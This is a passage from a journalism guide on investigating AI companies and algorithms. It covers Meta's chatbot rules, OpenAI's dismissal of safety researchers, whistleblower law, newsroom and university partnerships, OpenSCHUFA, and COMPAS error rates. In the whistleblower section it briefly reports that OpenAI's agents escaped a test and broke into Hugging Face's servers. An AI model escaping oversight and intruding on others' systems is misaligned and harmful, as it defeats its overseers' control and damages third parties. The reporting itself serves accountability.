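On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to produce. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, invent medical information, or help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

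Other news organisations had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. A company can call such conversations a malfunction or say that the reporter provoked them, but those defences are much harder to sustain once it is known that the company's written rules permit them. The document shows what Meta permitted, but it does not show how often its chatbots behaved that way.

Reuters sent questions to Meta before publication. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Dawn's reprint of the Reuters story, reports that the company confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after receiving the questions. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that those passages were erroneous and that Meta's policies prohibited such content, but admitted that the company had enforced its policies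 inconsistently. He also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company declined to provide the updated rules, so nobody outside could confirm what it had changed.

The day after Reuters published its report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee he chaired and asked Meta for every version of the document by 19 September. Later in August, 44 state attorneys general cited the report in a letter warning AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they limit that harm. By then, parents had begun suing over harm from chatbots, so the Reuters report was probably not the only cause of the orders.

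None of these steps is a finding that Meta broke the law. The FTC used a power to study an industry, which can end in a report without any enforcement. It is unclear what the FTC's study or Hawley's inquiry has concluded about the rules. The companies acted faster. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes how both responded to criticism with new rules for teenagers' use of chatbots.

### Claims that readers cannot check

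Vox could publish its evidence, but many stories about AI companies rely on unnamed sources describing events that left no public record. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little they alleged in the accompanying newspaper article. The only specific complaint from Kokotajlo, an organiser of the group, was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. The signatories said they gave so little detail because their agreements forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but someone with nothing more to tell could give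 the same explanation.

Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. In October 2026, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the letter cites *The New York Times* for the executives' reply that tests had to move fast so models could ship on time. A reporter who cites both the newspaper and the letter for that reply therefore has only one source. The letter itself adds that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

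Leakers also choose what to leak. An employee who has lost an internal argument may hand over the memo that supports their side and leave out the reply. Reporters can ask for the whole thread and look for someone who took the opposite view. They have a harder time correcting for their own interests. A reporter who will need the same source again has a reason to avoid awkward questions about that source's role in events. Reporters who depend on a company for interviews and early access to products also have a reason to criticize it less.

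Careful reporters tell readers whether each source saw the events, how many sources independently confirmed the claim, and what each might gain by talking, as far as they can without identifying them. They also include the company's reply in enough detail to show what it denies. For example, "OpenAI disputes this" is too vague if the company disputes only the motive.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

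In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and on 9 October the Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News.

OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details of what they had done.

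Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said the researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement among staff.

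Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), which carries the *Journal*'s reporting, says the three fought to let outsiders look at the company's systems. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered.

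Without the policies or the messages, an outsider cannot tell which account is right. The dispute was about contact with outside researchers and an evaluator the company had invited in, which shows that people who leak to the press are not the only ones at risk. The case also shows a limit of the advice reporters usually give their sources. Encryption stops others from reading an intercepted message, and a timer deletes it, but anyone who examines the phone may still see the contact's name and the timer. Disappearing messages remain sensible for a confidential source, but they may leave an employee who shared nothing improper unable to prove it.

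### Who the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they cover and, above all, in whether they protect someone who goes to a reporter. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends an older whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is only a bill.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Protection for going to the press |
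|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | None |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority | Yes, under conditions |
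| US federal bill | AI workers | Security lapses, violations of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers to the public | Congress, the Justice Department, other authorities or the employer | None |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers it protects. An engineer who trains a model may see the same danger as a colleague on the safety team but have no claim under the act. Sayidali and colleagues also criticise its definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so rules that let a chatbot flirt with a child would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report a breach of the law to the authorities, but many dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal.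 SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so the act would probably not protect a safety researcher merely for talking to one.

European law is the most useful of the three to a journalist's source. A whistleblower can go public if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success. If they then lose their job, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. This rule could decide many cases, since motive is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting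 to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. But the directive covers only breaches of the law, and a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce it.

The US bill would let workers report dangers that are not yet illegal. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have written in support. But the bill had not left committee by June 2026, more than a year after Grassley introduced it. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance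 of a vote. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

For now, an AI company employee in the United States who sends a document to a reporter has little protection under laws written for AI. Labour law protects many non-managers who speak publicly about their pay and working conditions, but it is doubtful that a warning about a model counts as speech about either. A reporter should tell a potential source this before accepting anything, and suggest that they call their own lawyer from a personal phone. In Europe, the lawyer may well advise reporting to the relevant authority first, because a source who doesn't can lose their protection.

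## Money, skills and partnerships between newsrooms and universities

A reporter who obtains a scoring model or thousands of credit reports still has to work out what they show, and few newsrooms employ people who can. Many investigations of algorithms therefore rely on outside help, such as foundation grants, university statisticians or members of the public who share their own records.

### What an investigation needs

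Uli Köppen, who ran the AI + Automation Lab at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, gave each new idea four weeks. Her team continued only if it had a decent hypothesis by then. She explained this in *Peeking into the Black Box*, an article from about 2023 by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated systems. She said a newsroom has to be pragmatic because a reporter could spend years on such questions and get a doctorate out of them.

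Those four weeks are only for deciding whether to begin. BR and the magazine *Der Spiegel* spent most of a year investigating the credit agency SCHUFA. The journalists had to turn photographs of paper credit reports into tables before they could calculate anything. They had a data scientist, but they also had to ask bank insiders how lenders use the score, Marcel Pauly of *Der Spiegel*'s data team recalled in *SPIEGEL ONLINE*, a newsletter interview. His colleague Patrick Stotz added that most specialist reporters could not take part in the technical work and had to rely on the data team. Editors usually have to rely on it too, and cannot catch a statistical mistake the way they would catch a misquotation.

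Legal advice is the cost that newsrooms most easily forget. In 2017 *Der Spiegel* and AlgorithmWatch asked people to install a browser plug-in that ran set Google searches, and about 4,400 volunteers supplied almost six million results. Christina Elmer, who worked on the project at the magazine, writes in *Algorithms in the Spotlight* that the legal department's help was essential, partly because volunteers had to understand what would happen to their data. The team found no sign of the "filter bubble" it was looking for, which shows that an editor has to pay for the lawyers and the plug-in before knowing whether there is a story.

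Elmer, by about 2023 a professor of journalism in Dortmund, told AlgorithmWatch that stories about algorithms often brought in fewer readers and subscribers than they deserved. The data journalists who could do the work had spent three years on COVID, energy and climate dashboards. Köppen said that everybody at conferences found the subject cool but very few outlets put money into it. She also said that too few people moved from technical degrees into the media, and salaries are one reason for this.

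According to Elmer's figures, *Der Spiegel*'s opening article on SCHUFA reached about 335,000 people, though most came from the magazine's own pages, and about 220,000 read a colleague's account of how wrong SCHUFA data had made it hard to get an internet contract. So the subject can attract readers, but one reporter can write the colleague's story in a few days, while the statistical analysis takes a team months and may attract no more readers.

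The same shortage appears in China. Researchers who studied 23 high-profile Chinese investigations of AI found that reporters relied overwhelmingly on interviews, fieldwork and experts, and rarely used outside tests or other technical methods. Most of the journalists had backgrounds in social or business reporting, one of the researchers wrote in Sixth Tone (*For Chinese Journalists, An Uphill Battle to Scrutinize AI*). People in the industry blamed tight budgets and the cost of technical staff. This is plausible, but the study did not compare these newsrooms with richer ones. The older methods sometimes worked, since some companies changed their algorithms after such investigations. In 2020, the reporter Lai Youxuan produced a groundbreaking story about the algorithms of two food delivery companies, even though engineers there mostly refused to talk.

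A reporter without technical training can do a lot by knowing whom to ask. The Spanish freelancer Pablo Jiménez Arandia barely knew what an algorithm was when he began covering them in 2020. He passes documents he can't follow to a data reporter or a trusted specialist. In 2024 he was on a team that reconstructed RisCanvi, a risk score used in Catalan prisons, and an association of inmates' relatives helped him find a prisoner willing to describe it. Reporters can also take free courses, such as the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Introducing Algorithmic Literacy for Journalists*, which has a module on running a simple audit.

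AI tools have probably made programming less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reports in a 2026 briefing that investigative journalists tend to use AI to save time on laborious tasks. AI is much less useful for deciding which groups to compare or persuading a prison official to explain a form. A team that pastes confidential files into a commercial chatbot gives a copy to a technology company, possibly the one it is investigating.

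### What grants pay for

Published figures on newsroom cuts rarely separate out algorithm reporting. The International Fund for Public Interest Media, which supports news outlets in poorer countries, called 2025 one of the hardest years on record for newsrooms because of "dramatic cuts" in international support. According to its *New Data Shows Resilience of Newsrooms in the Global South*, 72% of the outlets it funds had nevertheless increased their income from other sources, by an average of 26%. The fund takes this as a sign that its grants stabilise newsrooms. It may be right, but it presumably chose outlets it expected to survive, and it gives no comparable figure for outlets it turned down.

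Fellowships are the main form of support aimed specifically at this work. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, offers up to $25,000 over ten months for 2026–27, up from $20,000 in the programme's early days. Media Rights Agenda's *Pulitzer Center Opens Applications for 2026–2027 AI Accountability Fellowships* reports that the programme has supported 35 journalists in four years. A freelancer may take a third of the grant as a stipend, about $830 a month, and the rest is for reporting costs such as travel, records and data analysis. Staff reporters' employers must keep paying their salaries. The grant therefore does not pay for most of a reporter's time.

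AlgorithmWatch's European programme is smaller. Its first round, funded by the German Postcode Lottery, offered five fellowships at €1,200 a month for six months. According to the listing *Reporting Fellowship*, the round from November 2025 to May 2026 paid €7,400 before tax, also for six months. The stipend had therefore risen by less than 3% in about three years. Around 150 people applied for eight places, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship*. Fellows also get mentoring and help with publication, and AlgorithmWatch expects at least one story, report or similar piece of work in return.

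The Pulitzer Center (2026) says AI coverage has gone from a niche to a staple since its first fellowships in 2022. The expensive part of that coverage still seems small, since the Center reports 35 fellows in four years, or about nine a year across five continents.

### Ways of working with a university

The cheapest arrangement is to ask an academic to look for flaws in the method. Köppen's team at BR looked for "sparring partners" at universities who would say whether an analysis made sense. It is best to ask before collecting any data, because a statistician who sees only the finished result can point out a bad sample but can't fix it. The reviewer should also see the full calculations, because a professor who has read only a two-page summary has not checked the work, even if the story quotes them as an expert.

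In a joint analysis, the academics produce some of the findings themselves. The Digital Witness Lab at Princeton University did this for a 2024 story in *Rest of World*, a technology news site, about how India's ruling party, the BJP, uses WhatsApp. The lab analysed messages from 20 groups in the weeks around the opening of the Ram Temple in January 2024, and published its method separately in the Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups*. The reporter, Srishti Jaswal, was a Pulitzer Center fellow, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund notes. The story was a case study of one small town, so the 20 groups cannot show how the party uses WhatsApp across India.

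The Digital Witness Lab is a more permanent arrangement. Surya Mattu, an engineer and journalist, set it up at Princeton's technology policy centre to build software and hardware that capture data from closed apps, for newsrooms that lack such tools. Its first project, WhatsApp Watch, monitored public groups for misinformation, according to Princeton CITP. Mattu had earlier built a browser extension at ProPublica that gathered data on Facebook's advertising, and Princeton CITP says he drew on that work in designing the lab. A lab can keep a tool running after a newsroom has moved on to another story, but it needs money every year. In a description of a grant it received, Brown Institute's *Digital Witness Lab*, the lab said it had spent a year in "start-up mode" and would use part of the money to plan how to become financially sustainable.

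Newsrooms can also share a tool and report separately. Before Germany's 2017 election, *Der Spiegel*, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the television news programme *Tagesschau*, which normally compete, asked their audiences to install ProPublica's tool for collecting political Facebook advertisements. It gathered about 600 advertisements in two weeks. Elmer says the aim was to reach as many people as possible, which no single outlet could do as well. But a fault in a shared tool puts the same mistake into every partner's story, and readers may take the agreement between the stories as confirmation.

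### OpenSCHUFA

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, and banks, landlords and phone companies use its credit scores. In 2014 the country's highest civil court let it keep its formula secret. Early in 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the German branch of the Open Knowledge Foundation, an open-data group, began OpenSCHUFA, a project to collect people's credit reports and use them to find out how the score worked.

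The two groups set a crowdfunding target of €50,000, mainly to build the software. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* asked volunteers to order their free report, photograph the main table and upload it. Volunteers could also give their age, sex, income, postcode and how often they had moved. *Der Spiegel* and BR then analysed the anonymous files. The two newsrooms stayed separate from the campaign groups, especially from the crowdfunding, and Elmer writes that this ruled out any official partnership or joint evaluation of the data.

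More than 30,000 people requested a SCHUFA report through the project, but only about 3,000 uploaded it. Reports took weeks to arrive by post, and the organisers could not remind people to upload them because they had chosen not to collect e-mail addresses. Stotz told Diakopoulos that asking for an optional e-mail address might have been better (*What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms*, CJR, 2019). That would also have let reporters contact the people with the strangest files.

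The newsrooms published in November 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* puts the number of reports they analysed at roughly 2,000. They found that:

- some people had poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them, such as an unpaid debt;
- for almost a quarter of people in the data, SCHUFA had at most three pieces of business information, as Köppen (2020), in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important*, recalls;
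- older people, women and people who seldom moved scored better;
- SCHUFA supplied several versions of its score at once, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10 per cent.

OpenSCHUFA's donors chose themselves, which affects some findings more than others. Suppose that 1,000 young men and 1,000 older men have credit files, and 100 in each group have a bad score. Half of the young men with bad scores donate their files because a bank has refused them, but only a tenth of the other young men donate, giving 50 bad files and 90 good ones. A tenth of all the older men donate out of curiosity, giving 10 bad files and 90 good ones. In the donated data, 36% of the young men have bad scores, compared with 10% of the older men, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. Nobody knows whether OpenSCHUFA's donors behaved this way, but the data are not enough to rule it out.

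The finding about versions is much more reliable. It compares two scores for the same person at the same time, so that person's reason for donating cannot explain the difference. A single file is enough to show that such differences occur, though not how often. The same is true of poor scores given to people without a negative record.

*MA Social bias in scoring*, a master's thesis by waackph, later used the data that *Der Spiegel* had organised. It compared people with similar characteristics and found a strong link between age and score. The advantage for women was much weaker, and it almost vanished in version 3 of both the bank score and the mail-order score. Living in the former East Germany made no clear difference. A headline saying that SCHUFA favours women would therefore have been true mainly of older versions of its scores, which is a good reason to share data after publication.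 But matching people by income or family status doesn't correct for donors who took part because of their score.

*Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in the banking trade journal *bank und markt*, criticised the project on several grounds. It repeated SCHUFA's calculation that the sample was 0.0042% of the people on file. That small share is not itself a problem, since a random sample of 2,800 would estimate a national percentage to within about two points. The article's stronger objections were that the donors came from particular social milieus, as the Open Knowledge Foundation had admitted, and that the formula remained secret. It also argued that a lower score for young men might be accurate, because more of them get into serious debt.

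OpenSCHUFA could not answer that last argument, because a credit report does not show whether the person went on to pay. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) concluded that the scoring procedure was "broken" because some people had poor scores without negative records. That goes further than the evidence, since a score is a prediction and has to be tested against outcomes. The Austrian privacy group noyb has since planned something closer to such a test. It says in *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* that it will work with a professor of financial mathematics to compare more than 28,000 scores from another credit agency, CRIF, with people's actual finances.

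The organisers had meant to correct the sample by appealing to under-represented groups. They gave up because SCHUFA began putting much less information in its free reports once the GDPR applied in May 2018, which made later donations unusable. The reports no longer contained the scores from different versions, which had produced one of the best findings. Anyone who depends on a company's printouts should collect them quickly and expect the format to change.

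SCHUFA has since introduced a new score, which adds up points for twelve criteria. It says consumers and companies now see the same number. According to Biallo (2026), a German personal finance publisher, SCHUFA says age and sex are not among the criteria. But one criterion is the age of a person's oldest credit card, which a 22-year-old is unlikely to score well on. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports that young people were among those who complained to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, though the federation warns that its cases cannot show how common the problem is. Different versions of the score are still in use. SCHUFA says about a quarter of the companies that used its old industry scores have switched, and it expects about half to have switched by the end of 2026.

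### What to agree at the start

Elmer advises partners to agree on their roles, a timeline and how they will describe each other before they begin. Otherwise their descriptions may conflict, as they did for OpenSCHUFA. AlgorithmWatch wrote that *Der Spiegel* supported the project "as media partner", while Elmer wrote that an official partnership was impossible. Both probably meant the same loose arrangement. But a company looking for bias could quote AlgorithmWatch's description against the magazine, and readers could attribute the campaigners' claim of a "broken" procedure to the journalists, who had stressed that their data were not representative.

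The most predictable dispute between newsrooms and universities is over when to publish. A reporter may need to publish before a council votes on a contract, but peer review can take many months, and an academic may fear that a journal will reject results that have already appeared in a newspaper. If the partners don't settle this early, the story may miss the vote or the academic may withdraw just before publication. They can ask the journal about its policy in advance and have two outside statisticians check the analysis in confidence, with a deadline of a few weeks. The newspaper then publishes the method alongside the story, and the journal article follows. The story should not describe the statisticians' check as peer review.

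University researchers, unlike journalists, usually need approval from an ethics board before they study people. A common mistake is applying after the newsroom has collected the data, when the board may refuse to let the academics use it because the volunteers never consented to research. Applying first takes longer, and the board may ask for a consent form that frightens off sources. It also helps if the university handles only anonymous tables and the reporters conduct the interviews.

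An academic may not be able to promise a source the same secrecy as a reporter can. Boston College told former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews sealed until they died, but American courts ordered it to hand over some of the recordings for a British police investigation. A public university may also have to answer FOI requests about its staff's e-mails, and a professor who later testifies as an expert witness may have to disclose working papers. The simplest protection is for the newsroom never to tell the university who its sources are, and to keep their names out of shared folders, file names and calendar invitations.

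Problems with the custody of data are harder to notice. Two years after publication, a student may leave with a copy on a laptop, or the newsroom may delete the only version that could be used to answer a critic. The agreement should name one organisation that holds the original, list who may have copies, and say when each will delete them. It should also say whether others may reuse the data. The SCHUFA thesis was possible because *Der Spiegel* shared its tables, but volunteers need to know about such reuse before they upload anything.

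Credit matters because the partners' careers depend on different things. A scientist needs to be an author on a paper, and thanks at the bottom of a news story count for little. Data journalists may spend months cleaning files and then find themselves thanked in the paper as "the media partner". Resentment over this can end an otherwise good partnership, so the partners should agree who will be named as an author on the story and the paper before anyone knows how good the results are.

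The hardest question is who may stop publication. If a university can block a story, its lawyers may do so when a company threatens to sue or is also a donor. If the academics have no say, the newspaper can print a number they know to be wrong. A sensible rule lets each partner veto the figures it produced and the use of its name, but leaves the decision to publish with the editor. The partners also need to decide who deals with the company under investigation. SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions at length but then forbade them to quote or even summarise its answers, so readers never saw its defence. Reporters should therefore agree with the company on how they may use its answers before accepting them.

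### Who pays, and what they may want

A funder can influence an investigation by choosing its subject. AlgorithmWatch's latest fellowships concentrated on digital surveillance and intimate images made with AI, so a reporter interested in credit scoring was less likely to get one. This problem is milder than it sounds because newspapers that depend on advertising choose subjects too. Elmer believes commercial publishers would never have paid for many of the stories that the non-profit newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup produced. But a newsroom that depends on one large foundation can lose its whole investigative team when the foundation changes its priorities. The newsroom should also find out whether the foundation's money comes from companies the newsroom covers.

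Personal ties need the same attention. AlgorithmWatch announced that Elmer had become a shareholder after leaving *Der Spiegel*. Its article about the state of the field, written by a former AlgorithmWatch fellow, quotes her at length, along with one of the organisation's reporters. The article discloses her shareholding and the author's fellowship, so readers can take into account that the people describing a shortage of money for this work also want more of it.

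Research paid for by the company under study is harder to judge. SCHUFA financed a 2024 report on credit agencies by the Hamburg research institute iff, and the group that guided the project included representatives of SCHUFA and the payments company Klarna (iff, 2024). The institute disclosed this, and its press release, published by idw, still said that "pigeonhole" thinking leads to unjustified refusals of credit. The release also suggested that fairer decisions might require additional information about consumers, which would suit SCHUFA because it sells such information. The suggestion may be right, but someone with no connection to SCHUFA should test it.

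AI companies now pay newsrooms and universities through licensing deals and grants. The Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI gave $5 million that year to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Vox Media signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, the same month its news site Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. Vox Media's journalists complained through their union that they had not been warned. In March 2025 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models for a group of universities and other research institutions.

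Publishers can reasonably defend taking money from AI companies. The companies had been training models on their articles without paying, and a licence fee pays for something publishers own, much like a fee for reprinting a photograph. The money can fund reporters, including those who investigate AI, and refusing it would not necessarily make a bankrupt newspaper more independent. Universities can add that academics cannot study the most powerful models without access and a lot of computing power, which they could rarely afford.

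Critics worry less about executives ordering editors to drop stories than about stories nobody proposes. If a licence worth a tenth of a publisher's income is up for renewal next spring, an editor knows without being told that a long investigation of the licensee would be awkward. The Associated Press reported both sides of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, which is evidence against simple censorship. But published work cannot settle whether reporters at licensed outlets avoid such stories, because there is no list of the ones they decided not to pitch.

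A company's influence over a newsroom or university lab it funds depends heavily on the terms. A fixed fee for an archive gives the company less influence than a grant it renews each year, and it has less influence when its money is a small share of the recipient's income. A newsroom can disclose the deal in every story about the company and keep the staff who negotiate it away from editorial decisions. A university lab should refuse any clause that lets the company approve results or delay them indefinitely. If the lab tests the company's model with free credits, it also needs enough money of its own to finish the tests, because the company can withdraw the credits after seeing the first results.

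## Measuring error and discrimination from records or from the model itself

To measure how often a risk score is wrong, an analyst has to know whether the system flagged each person and whether that person did what it predicted. Public records sometimes contain both. An analyst who has the model but no outcomes can find out which traits raise a score, but not how often the model is wrong about each group.

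### Counting the errors

Suppose a benefits office scores 1,000 claimants and later learns which of them committed fraud:

| | Committed fraud | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An analyst can work out three figures from this table:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent people the system flagged, here 180 of 900, or 20%.
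- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who committed fraud and whom the system missed, here 30 of 100, or 30%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had committed fraud, here 70 of 250, or 28%.

The office could truthfully say that it wrongly flags only 20% of innocent claimants, and a critic could truthfully say that 72% of the people it flags are innocent. Both percentages count the same 180 people, but the office divides them by the 900 innocent claimants and the critic divides them by the 250 people flagged. A journalist who reports an "error rate" therefore has to say which errors it counts and out of how many people.

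Overall accuracy is even less informative. The system classified 790 of the 1,000 claimants correctly, or 79%, but a system that flagged nobody would have classified 90% correctly.

The analyst looks for discrimination by making a separate table for each group and comparing the rates. Comparing one rate may show bias against a group, while comparing another shows none or even bias in its favour.

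### The dispute over COMPAS

This happened with COMPAS, the American score for predicting reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its reporters' 2016 analysis of scores they obtained through a public records request. The scores covered all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. Broward used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release until trial. Judges elsewhere also used it in sentencing, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed in *State v. Loomis* in 2016.

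The reporters then looked up each defendant's later criminal record, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 of these matches at random and found that 3.75% were wrong. They counted someone as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gave in its own guide. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as a flag. Its final sample had 7,214 people, most of them black or white:

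| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high COMPAS score. Among those who were arrested again, white people were much more likely than black people to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

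Northpointe argued in a 37-page critique that COMPAS was fair because its scores were about equally predictive for both groups, as the last row of the table suggests. It also objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low by counting medium scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only high scores widened the gap, and that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a high score.

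ProPublica also controlled for age, sex, criminal record and whether defendants went on to reoffend. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, so those factors do not explain the whole gap. COMPAS draws on more than 130 questions, and answers that ProPublica did not have might explain more of it, though some of those answers could be proxies for race.

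### Why both sides had their numbers right

The two sides were measuring different things, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score could hardly have satisfied both. The three rates are tied together by the share of the group that reoffends, which she calls p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from the table of flagged and unflagged people. The system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

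Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group half reoffend, so p is 0.5. The system flags 325 of those 500 people. For 60% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, which is an FPR of about 0.43. In the second group p is 0.4. The system flags 260 of the 400 who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who do not, so the FPR is about 0.29. Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders, but a person who does not reoffend is one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

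In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Because these rates differ, a score that is equally predictive for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both, unless it produces no false positives. Northpointe and ProPublica had both calculated correctly but disagreed about which kind of equality matters, which is not a mathematical question.

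Measuring error rates can show the trade-offs between different standards of fairness. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the scores equally predictive for both groups, would mean failing to flag around 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Letting the predictive values differ a little would reduce accuracy less, and she thinks this may be better in some cases. One way is to set a different threshold for each race, but that would be legally risky in the United States.

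The data ProPublica published became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a mistake in it. ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had been scored by 1 April 2014. It left out people with later scores who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had reoffended.

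Removing them cuts the share of people who reoffended from 45% to 36%. It also lowers the positive predictive value from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates hardly change. ProPublica's main finding about race still held, but ProPublica had overstated how often flagged defendants reoffended. Northpointe used the same data in its critique and also missed the mistake. Barenstein found it by plotting the number of defendants by the date of their score, a check that takes a few minutes and is worth doing on any dataset that follows people over time.

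### Rotterdam: testing the model without the outcomes

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine *WIRED*, had the model but did not know which people in the training data had committed fraud, so it could not fill in a table like ProPublica's. Instead, it ran the model thousands of times to see what changed a person's score.

The model consists of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a person, such as whether they are a woman, and each answer determines the next question. The last answer determines the number the person gets. Rotterdam's trees have up to nine questions each, and the training software built each new tree to correct errors in the earlier ones. The model combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Even someone who has the model file cannot simply read the rules from it, because the same trait may affect two people's scores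 differently.

The reporters made two comparisons for each trait. For gender, they first compared the scores of the real women and men in the training data. They then made two copies of the whole dataset, changed everyone to a woman in one and to a man in the other, and scored both. Any difference between the copies must come from how the model uses gender, since nothing else has changed. The reporters counted the top 10% of scores as high-risk, as the city had in its own evaluation.

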